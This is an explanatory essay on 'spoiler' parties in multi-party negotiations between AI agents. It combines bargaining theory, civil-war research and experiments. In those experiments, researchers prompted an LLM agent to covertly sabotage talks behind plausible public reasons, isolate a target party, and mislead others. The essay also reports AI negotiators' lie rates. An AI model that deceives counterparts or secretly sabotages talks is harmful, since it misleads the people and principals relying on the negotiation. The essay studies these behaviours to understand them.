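# Spoilers and deceptive commitment in negotiations between AI agents

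## The basic terms of bargaining between AI agents

AI agents have begun to negotiate on behalf of people and companies, mostly in experiments and in a few areas of commerce. Most research on them is about how good a deal an agent gets, but a smaller body of work is about what happens when one of the agents would prefer no deal.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. A company must settle the terms of a project with a funding ministry, local communities and advocacy groups. An AI agent negotiates for each of the five parties. They negotiate over five issues, such as the budget, the location and compensation, and each issue has four options, so there are 1,024 possible packages. A package passes if four of the five agents accept it. Four agents want an agreement, though some demand more than others. The fifth secretly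 gains if the talks fail. It has a believable public identity and gives plausible reasons for its votes, so when it votes no, the other four cannot tell whether it is sabotaging the talks or just holding out for better terms.

The fifth agent is a *spoiler*, meaning it prefers no agreement to every deal the other parties could accept. Understanding how it can affect a negotiation requires the ordinary bargaining terms, which apply to software much as they do to people.

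### How a language model negotiates

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. An *agent* is a model with a task and a way to act on it, here by making an offer or casting a vote. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for.

In the experiment by Sarker and colleagues, the model receives a prompt each turn containing the public description of the project and the rules, the agent's confidential instructions (its preferences, the least it should accept, and its role), a transcript of the most recent rounds, and a request for the next move. The model returns an action, a public explanation of it, and private reasoning. Only the action and the explanation enter the transcript that the other agents see. The researchers can also read the private reasoning and compare an agent's public reasons with its private ones.

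The five agents take turns proposing a complete package. The other four then vote simultaneously, and the proposer is counted as a yes vote. The first package with four yes votes becomes the agreement. If no package passes within fifteen rounds, the talks end.

Outside the laboratory, the principal has to supply the confidential instructions. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long office marketplace, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and in what manner. Their answers became the instructions for their agents, which were also Claude models. No human stepped in after that, even to approve a sale.

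### No-deal payoffs, thresholds and feasible deals

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues use a market with one seller and one buyer of coffee beans. The seller values a bean at $4 and the buyer values it at $8, so any price in between leaves both better off than not trading. At $6, each gains $2. At $7.50, the seller gains $3.50 and the buyer gains 50 cents. The price determines how they split the $4 gain, but not its size.

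A party's *no-deal payoff* is what it receives if the negotiation ends without agreement. Textbooks call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The seller's no-deal payoff is a bean worth $4 to it, and the buyer's is the money it did not spend. A party's *acceptance threshold* is the lowest value at which it gains from accepting a deal, and normally equals its no-deal payoff. In a price negotiation, the threshold is a price limit, so the seller should refuse anything below $4 and the buyer should refuse anything above $8.

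A *feasible deal* meets the threshold of every party whose consent is needed. Here, any price from $4 to $8 is feasible, a range negotiation theorists call the zone of possible agreement. Whether to include the endpoints is a matter of convention. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) exclude them in *PieArena* because a party with nothing to gain may walk away just to avoid the effort or risk.

Each side's threshold depends on its options outside the negotiation. Suppose a second buyer offers the seller $7 for the bean. The seller's no-deal payoff is now $7, so a deal with the first buyer is feasible only between $7 and $8. If the second buyer offers $9, the seller and the first buyer have no feasible deal left, and the seller is right to walk away. A failed negotiation therefore doesn't prove that anyone behaved badly. Zhu and colleagues ranked an AI model as a negotiator only after checking that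 it reliably walked away from talks in which no deal could benefit both sides.

### Private information and cheap talk

The coffee example looks easy because the reader knows both numbers, but the buyer does not know the seller's $4 and the seller does not know the buyer's $8. Facts that only one party knows are *private information*. In the five-party case, they include each agent's preferences, threshold and role, and therefore whether it wants a deal at all.

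Parties to a negotiation have a reason to misstate their private information. A seller who would accept $4.50 does better if the buyer believes its minimum is $7. A seller with a $7 offer elsewhere would also say that its minimum is $7, so the buyer cannot tell from the claim alone which seller it faces. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because they bind nobody and making them has no direct effect on payoffs. The public explanations that agents attach to their votes are cheap talk, but the votes are not, because a yes vote can commit the agent's principal to a deal.

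Zhu and colleagues measured how often AI agents lie in negotiations by having language models judge the transcripts, and checked those judgements against human annotators. Lie rates were often higher when agents bargained over price alone than when they negotiated several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23.3 percent in multi-issue talks and 50.4 percent in price-only bargaining, while the rates for OpenAI's o4-mini-high were 6.4 and 46.8 percent. Their plausible explanation is that when only price is at stake, most arguments concern costs, urgency or rival offers, none of which the other side can check.

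Cheap talk also affects the agents that receive it. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the counterpart is a simulator that sets each price before a language model writes the message. In some versions the wording reflected the counterpart's real stance, and in others it revealed little. Unexpectedly, all 13 models tested took a smaller share of the gains when the wording was informative, by about 1 to 6 percentage points, though for four of them the difference could be due to chance. Friendly wording led agents to concede too much, and pressure made their play brittle.

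### Scored games with several issues

Most negotiations that involve several organisations concern more than a price. To study them with language models, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, adapted a role-play exercise from negotiation teaching, and Sarker and colleagues built on their version. Each party holds a private score sheet that gives points to every option on every issue. The value of a deal to that party is the sum of its points for the options in the deal, up to a maximum of 100. If a deal *x* picks one option per issue, *x*₁ to *x*₅, its value to party *i* is

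*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *s*ᵢ(*x*₁) + *s*ᵢ(*x*₂) + *s*ᵢ(*x*₃) + *s*ᵢ(*x*₄) + *s*ᵢ(*x*₅),

where *s*ᵢ stands for the points on party *i*'s own sheet. The party compares the total with its threshold.

The sheets weight the issues differently, so the parties can increase the total gain through trades as well as divide it. A negotiation over price alone has no room for such trades. For example, a residents' group that cares little about the budget can give way on it in return for a site farther from its houses, and both sides benefit.

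The table uses invented numbers to show how scores, thresholds and a four-of-five rule fit together. The residents' 60 points for package B might consist of 30 for the site, 20 for compensation and 10 for everything else.

| Party | Threshold | Value of package A | Value of package B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 45 | 70 | 55 |
| Ministry | 50 | 62 | 58 |
| Residents | 55 | 40 | 60 |
| Environmental group | 50 | 52 | 51 |
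| Fifth party | 101 | 65 | 72 |

Package A meets three thresholds, one fewer than required. Package B meets four, so it is feasible, even though it is worse than A for three of the parties that would vote for it. No package can satisfy the fifth party, because its threshold is above the highest possible score. Researchers set a threshold this high to represent a party that prefers failure. Sarker and colleagues also ensured that each of their negotiations had at least one package that met the other four parties' thresholds.

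Each agent knows only its own row of the table and has a rough description of what the others are likely to care about. It has to find package B by making proposals and watching the reactions.

The two games use different rules to turn preferences into an outcome. The game of Abdelnabi and colleagues has six parties and 720 possible packages, of which about 55 are feasible. A package must meet the thresholds of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, so either of these two can block a deal alone. After 24 turns of discussion, the proposer names a final package, which passes or fails based on the parties' score sheets. In the game of Sarker and colleagues, the agents themselves vote on every proposal. An agent can therefore reject a package that is good for it in the hope of a better one, and an outside observer can't distinguish that vote from a spoiler's.

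### How well current agents negotiate, and where

In simple price bargaining, current agents rarely miss a feasible deal. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,800 negotiations each. When a feasible price existed, twelve of the models closed a deal in 95 to 99.9 percent of cases, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 52 percent. When no feasible price existed, the agents almost never made a deal. But deals are not hard to close in this simulator, since a fixed rule that gave up 30 percent of its remaining bargaining room with every offer also closed 99.9 percent of the feasible ones.

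The models differ more in how much they gain from a deal. Excluding GPT-4o-mini, they captured between 52 and 69 percent of the available gain, compared with 39 percent for the fixed rule. The strongest policy that Zhang and colleagues could compute for their simulator would have captured much more.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate against business-school students at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gains on average when bargaining over the price of a property. The students took slightly more, 53.8 percent, when negotiating a job offer with several issues, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had received coaching for that kind of task just beforehand.

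Stronger models tend to bargain better. In supply-chain contracts with private information, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that more capable models realised more of the gains and more reliably avoided contracts worse than no deal. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when its then-best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, traded people's real belongings. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people Haiku represented did not notice, rating their deals as fair as everyone else did. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who gave such instructions.

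Agents that do well in ordinary bargaining can still fall for odd tactics. GPT-5 bargained with a copy of itself over coffee beans 1,000 times, and every outcome left both sides better off. But when Huang and colleagues gave the buyer outlandish invented arguments to use, the GPT-5 seller occasionally sold at a loss.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from talks between two parties that both want a deal whenever a good one exists. It provides little information about how the same models cope in a group, or with a partner that wants the talks to fail.

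Companies already use AI to negotiate, but it is hard to measure how widely because much of the information comes from the companies that sell the tools. In 2023, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that the retailer used a chatbot from the company Pactum for smaller supplier contracts. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that more retailers are starting to try such tools, and cites Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart has used Pactum's bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Pactum (2026) claims that more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises use its tools, and names the drug maker AstraZeneca as a customer.

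Project Deal was smaller but better documented. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods. The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* describes agents that only shop: they search for products and buy them within a spending limit, without haggling. None of these accounts describes agents for several organisations bargaining over one package, so the evidence for that setting comes from experiments.

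## What makes a negotiating party a spoiler

Voting against an offer does not make a party a spoiler. The term describes a preference, and a formula makes it exact. Write *d*ᵢ for party *i*'s no-deal payoff, with *u*ᵢ(*x*) again standing for the value of deal *x* to it. Party *i* is a spoiler if

*d*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every deal *x* that the others could accept.

A party is a deal-seeker rather than a spoiler if even one such deal is worth more to it than *d*ᵢ. The value *u*ᵢ(*x*) must measure what the party gets once the deal takes effect, whether or not it voted yes. This matters wherever four votes out of five are enough, because a deal can then pass over one party's objection and still affect that party.

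### Four refusals of one offer

Suppose one party in a negotiation refuses package P. The others would also accept package Q, which is better for the refusing party. They could go ahead without that party but would rather not. The table gives invented scores for four possible refusing parties.

| Refusing party | Nobody agrees | It signs P | It signs Q | The others sign without it | Why it refuses P |
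|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainer | 40 | 50 | 65 | 40 | It expects to get Q |
| Greedy party | 40 | 50 | 65 | 40 | It wants more than Q |
| Honest party with no acceptable deal | 70 | 50 | 65 | 70 | It does better elsewhere |
| Spoiler | 70 | 50 | 65 | 30 | It gains if the talks fail |

The hard bargainer and the greedy party have identical scores. Both gain from P and gain more from Q, so both are deal-seekers. When someone offers Q, the hard bargainer accepts it, while the greedy party raises its demand because it has lost little by refusing so far. The greedy party may overreach and end up with 40, which it never wanted.

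The honest party and the spoiler are harder to tell apart, because each has 70 if nobody agrees and neither would gain by signing P or Q. But the honest party keeps its 70 whatever the others do, so it can leave the negotiation. It might be a company with a second site for its project. The spoiler falls to 30 if the others sign without it, so it has a reason to stay and vote no. It might be a contractor whose existing business the new project would replace.

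In a sale between two parties, this difference disappears, because when one refuses, the other has no one left to sign with. A coffee seller with a $9 offer elsewhere will refuse every price up to $8, and so will a seller who only came to waste the buyer's time. Telling them apart requires knowing why each is negotiating.

Calling a party a spoiler does not imply blame, because the definition also covers some parties that most people would sympathise with. Villagers whose valley a dam would flood may prefer no dam to any version of it. They cannot keep what they have by leaving the negotiation, so they are spoilers even if they are completely open about their preference and have a good case.

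The term "spoiler" comes from the study of civil wars, where it usually carries blame, and some scholars object to that. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Challenges to peacebuilding*, argue that calling a group a spoiler can itself be a tactic in the conflict, or can serve the interests of outside powers. The settlements those powers sponsor tend to follow one template of elections, free markets and human rights safeguards, and a group that resists the template gets the label. At the volume's workshops, some contributors thought spoilers were easy to identify by their stance against a peace process, while others thought the term depended largely on the bias of third parties.

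*Peace Building and Spoilers* (Newman and Richmond, 2006) adds that some supposed spoilers want to make a peace process fairer rather than destroy it. The preference definition already classes these groups as deal-seekers if the other parties could accept the fairer terms. If they couldn't, the definition is less helpful, because the group then prefers failure to every available deal, and a payoff table can't settle whether it is right to.

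### Stedman's definition and types

The political scientist Stephen John Stedman, who had been an observer in Angola in 1992, started the research on spoilers. Angola held elections that September under United Nations monitoring. Jonas Savimbi, leader of the rebel movement UNITA, rejected the result and returned to war, and about 300,000 people died. Many earlier researchers had assumed that parties to peace talks wanted peace but distrusted each other, so they saw guarantees and confidence-building as the remedy. These measures do nothing about a party that has decided to return to war.

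Stedman (1997), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, defined a spoiler as a leader or party that sees the coming peace as a danger to its power, interests and view of the world, and that uses violence to stop it. In the text republished under the same title, Stedman (2000) adds that such parties are combatants rather than spoilers until there is a peace process to undermine, which means until at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive agreement.

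Stedman then divides spoilers by their goals and, secondarily, by their commitment to those goals. A *limited* spoiler wants something specific, such as redress of a grievance, a share of power or basic security for its followers. It may still refuse to bargain over that demand, and it may make heavy sacrifices for it. A *total* spoiler wants exclusive power, and its preferences do not change. Any commitment it makes to peace is tactical. A *greedy* spoiler has goals that grow when the costs and risks of pursuing them are low and shrink when they are high.

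Only the total spoiler clearly fits the preference definition. A greedy spoiler wants a deal, but tries to get more out of it. A limited spoiler fits only if the other parties could not accept its one fixed demand, because it would then prefer failure to any deal they would accept. Stedman's example of the limited type is RENAMO, the rebel movement in Mozambique. It stalled on its commitments and threatened to boycott the elections and return to war, but eventually it accepted losing the elections, disarmed and went into parliament. By the preference definition, RENAMO was never a spoiler, or at least had stopped being one by the time a settlement it could accept was available.

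The other main division is between spoilers inside the process and those outside it. An *inside* spoiler signs an agreement and signals that it will comply, but then fails to meet key obligations. It tends to work by stealth because it wants the process to continue for as long as the process strengthens it against its adversary. It has to comply enough to look sincere without giving up its ability to fight. An *outside* spoiler has excluded itself or been excluded by others, and more often attacks openly. Stedman mentions assassinations of moderates and massacres timed to coincide with progress in the talks.

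The evidence for these types is thin, and Stedman calls the findings provisional. It consists of five cases from the 1990s, all with the United Nations as the main overseer of the peace. Stedman classed two of the parties as total spoilers, two as greedy and one as limited, based on evidence of their intentions at the time. That evidence could be very ambiguous. President Juvénal Habyarimana of Rwanda signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993 and then delayed setting up the transitional government they required. His conduct fitted two explanations. Some analysts thought he was an extremist who had signed for tactical reasons, while others thought he was a pragmatist who was constrained by extremists and feared for his life if he went ahead.

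### What carries over to software agents

The requirement that a spoiler use violence doesn't apply to an agent whose only moves are proposals, votes and messages. Newman and Richmond had already dropped this requirement for human conflicts. Their definition covers any actor that opposes a peaceful settlement and uses "violence or other means" to disrupt it. This includes parties that take part in the talks with no serious interest in compromise, and states, diasporas or companies that support a spoiler from abroad.

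A definition of spoilers by preference can include non-violent parties and still leave out a party that wants a deal but delays. There is a decent argument against defining them by non-violent conduct instead, because if every delay counts as spoiling, nearly everyone is a spoiler. CoESPU (2020), a training centre for peacekeeping police run by Italy's Carabinieri, pointed out that deliberate inaction and slowness in carrying out a peace agreement are often just a way of doing politics. Newman and Richmond quote a similar worry from the negotiation scholar Karin Aggestam, one of their contributors, who finds it difficult to distinguish spoiling from competitive negotiation.

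The definition also has to drop Stedman's condition that a party can be a spoiler only after somebody has signed an agreement. That condition would exclude the case tested in the five-party experiment by Sarker and colleagues described earlier, where the fifth agent tries to prevent the first agreement from forming.

The distinction between inside and outside spoilers still applies, with a small change. That fifth agent has a seat and a vote, and it works by stealth for the same reason Stedman's inside spoilers do. An outside spoiler would have no vote, so it would have to influence the agents that do, for instance by feeding them false information about the project, or put pressure on the people those agents represent.

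Stedman's idea of a spoiler type also applies to AI agents, although an agent's type has a different source. Stedman traces total spoilers to leaders who see the world in all-or-nothing terms, often with a radical ideology. A language model that negotiates for someone gets its aims largely from its confidential instructions. In the five-party experiment, the researchers wrote the spoiler's role into those instructions, so its preference for failure was as fixed as a total spoiler's. With a different prompt, the same model plays a cooperative ministry. Results from such experiments therefore concern total spoilers and may not hold for an agent that would settle if the terms or the costs changed.

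Stedman also asks whether the spoiling comes from a party's leader or from its followers. If it comes from the leader, a new leader can change the party. In Stedman's account, a negotiated settlement of Zimbabwe's civil war became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith. Similarly, an AI agent's obstruction may come from its principal or from the model. Replacing the model may be enough if it is misreading reasonable instructions, but it won't change a principal that wants the talks to fail.

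### Fixed types or opportunities

The best-known objection to Stedman's typology is that a party's power and opportunities explain its spoiling better than its type does. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major made this argument in *The Perils of Profiling* (2006). E-International Relations' *Identifying Spoiling Behavior and Spoiler Management Strategies*, a student essay that reviews the debate, quotes their central claim that "the kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler". On their account, any party can become greedy given the right opportunity. How far it goes depends mainly on how likely it thinks it is to change the situation by its own efforts, and on how much risk it will take to do so.

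The scores in the table above show how this could work. Suppose the greedy party has its eye on a package R, worth 90 to it, which the others currently reject. If it holds out, it gets R with probability *q* and otherwise ends up with 40. Holding out beats accepting Q when

90*q* + 40(1 − *q*) > 65,

which means when *q* is above one half. If the balance of power shifts so that its estimate of *q* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, it goes from accepting Q to refusing it, although its preferences have not changed at all.

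Opportunity affects the spoiler as well. If it refuses Q, the talks may fail, which gives it 70, or the others may sign without it, which gives it 30. Let *f* be the probability that the talks fail. Refusing has a higher expected payoff than the 65 from signing only if 70*f* + 30(1 − *f*) > 65, so *f* has to be above 0.875. A spoiler that thinks failure is less likely than that should sign Q. An observer would then see it cooperate and misjudge what it wanted.

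Greenhill and Major seem to be right that conduct follows opportunity, and other work on civil wars also suggests this. The political scientist Marie-Joëlle Zahar, in her chapter for Newman and Richmond, argues that insiders turn to violence only when their reasons for accepting peace have gone. The student essay also cites her example of the Palestine Liberation Organization, whose attitude to the peace process with Israel changed so often between 1993 and 2001 that neither "greedy" nor "total" describes it well. Andrew Reiter examined 300 peace agreements signed in civil wars since the start of the 1990s. *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (Nascimento, 2018) reports his conclusion that spoiling is basically a bargaining tool, that parties other than extremists use it, and that it seriously threatens an agreement only in specific circumstances. If he is right, many of the groups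 in his data are deal-seekers that use rough methods.

Stedman could reply that his typology already accounts for opportunity, because the greedy spoiler's goals expand and contract with costs and risks, much as Greenhill and Major say everyone's do. The disagreement is then about whether any parties are total spoilers, which carry on regardless of cost. Stedman classed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia and the CDR, a Hutu extremist party in Rwanda, as total spoilers. If even a few such parties exist, recognizing them matters a great deal, because concessions that would satisfy a limited spoiler make a total one stronger.

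The student essay takes a middle position, arguing that context shapes a party's incentives but that understanding them requires knowing the party's aims before the talks. Northern Ireland fits this fairly well. Roger Mac Ginty, another contributor to Newman and Richmond's volume, finds that violent groups opposed to the peace process of the 1990s had little effect on it. The process included the main armed organisations and penalised violence, and the opponents had no diamonds to sell and no sponsors abroad. The groups' aims led them to try to stop a settlement, but these circumstances kept them from succeeding.

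The preference definition is compatible with most of this, as long as "spoiler" isn't treated as a permanent trait. A party's no-deal payoff depends on its power. An army that expects to win has a high no-deal payoff, and a defeat lowers it. One offer from a stranger raised the coffee seller's no-deal payoff from $4 to $9. A party can therefore become a spoiler during the talks, or stop being one, without any change in its character. The label would be permanent only if no event could lower the party's no-deal payoff, as in the five-party experiment.

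### Cases near the boundary

Some parties negotiate for what the talks themselves provide. Oliver Richmond calls their aims *devious objectives*. These include time to regroup, international attention, legitimacy, money from a continuing conflict, and a way to avoid unwelcome concessions while the talks last. A party may also negotiate to get information. For example, a buyer may ask for quotes only to show them to its present supplier.

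A party that benefits from the talks themselves may want neither a deal nor a breakdown, because either would end the benefits. Suppose the talks can last fifteen rounds and each round is worth 3 points to it, on top of 65 for package Q or 40 for no agreement. Accepting Q in the first round gives it 68. Stalling to the end and letting the talks fail gives it 85. Stalling until the fifteenth round and then accepting Q gives it 110. By the preference definition this party is a deal-seeker, since it values Q above no agreement and would accept it in the last round. But it prefers talks that fail after fifteen rounds to an early deal, and if the others lose patience and leave in round nine, its delay will have prevented a deal just as a spoiler's would. If Q were worth only 35 to it, it would be a spoiler that also benefited from the delay.

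Spite gives a less obvious result. A spiteful party counts the other side's gain as its own loss. Go back to the coffee trade, with its $4 seller and $8 buyer, and suppose that every dollar the buyer gains bothers the seller as much as losing *k* dollars. At price *p*, the seller's satisfaction is

(*p* − 4) − *k*(8 − *p*).

With *k* = 1, the seller will sell only above $6, and with *k* = 3, only above $7. However large *k* gets, the seller will still trade at some price just under $8, because the buyer then gains so little that there is almost nothing to resent. Spite therefore raises the seller's minimum price but doesn't make it a spoiler. The trade becomes impossible only if the buyer is spiteful too. When both have *k* = 1, the seller needs more than $6 and the buyer needs to pay less than $6, so no price satisfies both.

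When parties negotiate over packages instead of prices, one spiteful party can be enough to block a deal. In the five-party example with invented scores from the previous section, package B puts the company, the ministry, the residents and the environmental group 10, 8, 5 and 1 points above their thresholds, a total of 24. Suppose the fifth party had an ordinary threshold of 60 instead of 101. B is worth 72 to it, a gain of 12. If it counts each point the others gain as a loss of more than half a point to itself, it prefers no deal to B. B is the only one of the two packages that the other four would all accept, and the parties can't adjust it in small steps as they could a price. If no other package is available, the fifth party is a spoiler, although a purely selfish party with the same score sheet would have accepted B.

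A party can also be a spoiler if it would accept a deal, but only one that no other party would accept. Suppose the fifth party's threshold were 85 and some package gave it 90 while leaving the others far below their thresholds. The fifth party sincerely wants that package, but it still counts as a spoiler because the definition considers only deals the others could accept, and it prefers failure to all of those. For the other parties, this ambitious party currently poses the same problem as a saboteur, though one might object to grouping the two together. If the others' alternatives got worse, they might come to accept the extreme package, and the ambitious party would then become a deal-seeker, while a party with a threshold of 101 would remain a spoiler.

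An agent may also stall because its principal told it to. A principal that wants a deal and one that wants to prevent it could both give the instruction "keep them talking, but agree to nothing before Friday." One company may have a board meeting on Thursday and be eager to sign the next day. Another may know that the project's funding lapses on Friday and want that to happen. Their agents would behave the same way, but the first represents a deal-seeker and the second a spoiler, because the relevant payoffs are the principal's. The agent might not know which kind of principal it has, and then reading its private reasoning would not help either.

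Lastly, an agent can block a deal that it was supposed to want. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the feasible deals in the price-bargaining tests by Zhang and colleagues, although nobody had asked it to sabotage them. Aggestam notes that in peace processes, too, it is hard to firmly distinguish intentional spoiling from spoiling that is merely a consequence of someone's actions, and Mac Ginty writes of "accidental spoiling". Under the preference definition, an incompetent agent is a deal-seeker that acts against its own preferences. It can harm the other parties just as much as a competent spoiler can, but a clearer prompt or a better model might fix its incompetence, while neither would change a competent spoiler's preferences.

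### Spoiling without lying, and lying without spoiling

None of these distinctions depends on whether the party tells the truth. A party is a spoiler because of its aim, and parties with any aim can use deception.

A spoiler can be open about its aims. The CDR openly opposed compromise with the Tutsi-led rebels in Rwanda, and the rebels vetoed any role for it in the new government partly because of the beliefs it professed. But it hid its methods. In January 1994 a defector told the United Nations force about militias training for genocide and lists of moderates to assassinate. The villagers below the dam have no hidden methods. They can truthfully announce at the first meeting that they will vote against every version of the project.

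Parties that want a deal often lie. Most of the lies that Zhu and colleagues counted in price bargaining came from agents that stood to gain from a sale and wanted a larger share of the gain. Parties that want an agreement also break the promises they make in it. Stedman points out that a signatory that cheats on a peace accord may still want it to succeed. It may cheat out of greed, because it wants more than it agreed to, or out of fear, because it does not trust its adversary with its security. A deceptive commitment is therefore weak evidence that a party is a spoiler. A later section discusses better evidence.

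Spoilers have a particular reason to deceive when the other parties can reach a deal without them. The spoiler in the table gets 70 if the talks fail and 30 if the others sign alone. If it reveals that it wants the talks to fail, the others can stop trying to win its vote and look for a package that passes without it. If it convinces them that it is only bargaining hard, they may spend many rounds improving an offer it would never accept.

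## When one party's refusal can stop an agreement

A spoiler that hides its aim can waste the other parties' time, but whether it can prevent a deal depends largely on the rule for accepting one. A party has a *veto* if no deal can pass without its consent. If all parties must agree, each has a veto, and a spoiler can block any deal by refusing every proposal. If four out of five must agree, no party has a veto, and a spoiler needs at least one other party to refuse too.

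### Pivotal votes

A vote is *pivotal* if it decides whether a proposal passes, given how the others voted. Suppose an honest party proposes a package to four others, and each honest voter accepts with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. The proposer counts as accepting, so if four of the five parties must accept, the proposal needs three more acceptances.

When all four voters are honest, the probability of getting at least three is

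4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82.

If four honest agents each accept a proposal independently with probability 0.8, and three acceptances are enough to pass it, the proposal passes with probability of about 0.82. If one of the four is instead a spoiler that always refuses, the other three must all accept, and the probability falls to 0.8³, or about 0.51. Under a unanimity rule, the proposal passes with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, if all four are honest, and never passes if one is a spoiler.

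| Rule | All voters honest | One voter is a spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five must accept | 97% | 90% |
| Four of five must accept | 82% | 51% |
| All five must accept | 41% | 0% |

Under the four-of-five rule, the spoiler lowers the chance of agreement by 31 percentage points, even though it has no veto. The rule tolerates only one refusal, so once the spoiler refuses, a refusal by any of the three honest voters blocks the agreement. The harm depends on how often honest voters refuse. If each accepts with probability 0.95, the spoiler lowers the chance of passing from 99 to 86 percent. If each accepts with probability 0.6, the chance falls by more than half, from 48 to 22 percent.

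Honest voters can easily overlook this change in their position. If everyone is honest, a given voter is pivotal when exactly two of the other three accept, which happens 38 percent of the time. If one of those three is a spoiler, the voter is pivotal whenever the remaining two accept, which happens 64 percent of the time. A hard bargainer that rejects a good package because it thinks it will probably get another chance is therefore more likely to block the package than it realises.

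In the five-party game run by Sarker and colleagues, some proposals that all four honest parties could have accepted failed because one honest hard bargainer and the spoiler both refused them. This happened in about 90 percent of the failed games with one model and up to 48 percent with another. In just 0.8 percent of these cases, the hard bargainer recognised in its private reasoning that its own vote was decisive.

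The calculation above covers a single proposal. If votes were independent across rounds, five honest proposals would produce a deal 97 percent of the time, even with a spoiler present. Sarker and colleagues' game allows fifteen rounds, and the spoiler makes the proposal in at most three of them. Yet with the two models they examined most closely, fewer than half of the games ended in a deal when the agents carried nothing over from earlier games. (With two other models, about 95 percent did.) Honest refusals are not independent, because a hard bargainer that refuses in round two usually still has the same reason to refuse in round three.

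### Blocking a deal without a veto

A spoiler can also steer the others toward a package that somebody else will refuse. In the earlier example with invented scores, package B was feasible. Package A was better for the company, the ministry and the environmental group, but it left the residents 15 points below their threshold.

A spoiler in that negotiation could argue for A, and the three parties that gain from it would agree. When the company proposes A, the residents refuse, and the spoiler also refuses, objecting to some detail. A fails with three acceptances. The group has spent a round on A that it could have spent on B, and the residents seem to be the ones blocking an agreement.

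This tactic has a limit under the four-of-five rule. The spoiler can't propose A itself, because the proposer counts as accepting, and with the other three acceptances A would pass. It can only propose packages that at least two other parties would reject, which makes its proposals look more extreme. If the rule instead requires the consent of every other party, the spoiler only needs a package that one of them would reject.

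### The experiment with GPT-4

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this tactic in 2023 with GPT-4, the strongest model they evaluated. They ran three variants of their six-party game. In the compromising variant, they prompted all six agents to prefer any deal above their threshold to no deal, and to look for a balanced one. In the greedy variant, one or more agents tried to maximise their own scores while still seeking an agreement.

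In the adversarial variant, the researchers prompted the environmental group's agent to sabotage the talks or, if a deal seemed likely anyway, to get as much out of it as possible. The agent's no-deal payoff was above 100, so no deal could satisfy it. The researchers also suggested that it isolate one party by promoting deals that this party would oppose and others might support. They named the party in the targeted version and let the agent choose one in the untargeted version.

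The outcome of this game depends on score sheets rather than votes, so the saboteur could affect it only by influencing what the proposer and the other parties said and proposed.

When all six agents were compromising, 81 percent of the games ended in a deal that passed. The rate was 63 percent with an untargeted saboteur and 58 percent with a targeted one. It was lowest, at 27 percent, with a greedy proposer. This agent was trying to reach a deal, but it had a veto and the final say on the package, and it conceded less of its own score during the talks.

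The transcripts give some idea of why the untargeted saboteur did less harm than it might have. Its proposals clearly opposed the majority, which at least one agent noted in its private reasoning, and the compromising agents often repeated what the majority wanted. The targeted attack worked better, especially when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder. The three then formed a powerful coalition against the victim. The victim also scored lower in the final deals, so this saboteur could hurt another party even when it did not stop the agreement.

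### How far to trust these figures

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each variant about 20 times. (Rates such as 81 and 63 percent can't come from exactly 20 games, so the counts must have varied a little.) For two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each from *n* games, the usual 95 percent margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

With the untargeted saboteur, the rate fell from 0.81 to 0.63, a drop of 18 percentage points. With 20 games in each condition, the margin of error is 27 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 9-point rise to a 45-point drop. The targeted saboteur's effect is no clearer, at a drop of 23 points, give or take 28. Only the greedy proposer's effect, a drop of 54 points, give or take 26, is too large to attribute to chance.

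The variants also had different conditions for success, a problem that more games would not fix. In the compromising variant, a deal could succeed even if one party without a veto fell below its threshold. In the adversarial variant, the saboteur is always below its threshold, so a deal has to satisfy all five of the other parties. The success rate could therefore fall even if the saboteur said nothing.

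In the published results for the compromising games, 33 percent of the final deals satisfied all six parties and would pass the stricter test. Another 48 percent satisfied exactly five parties, and these would pass only if the environmental group was the dissatisfied party. The fair baseline is therefore between 33 and 81 percent, so the 63 percent rate with an untargeted saboteur could be well below or well above it.

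Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with other models and 20 games per variant. They did not run GPT-4 again, so the table shows GPT-4's original rates beside the new rates for the other models.

| Variant | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
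| Untargeted saboteur | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Targeted saboteur | 58% | 70% | 85% |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |

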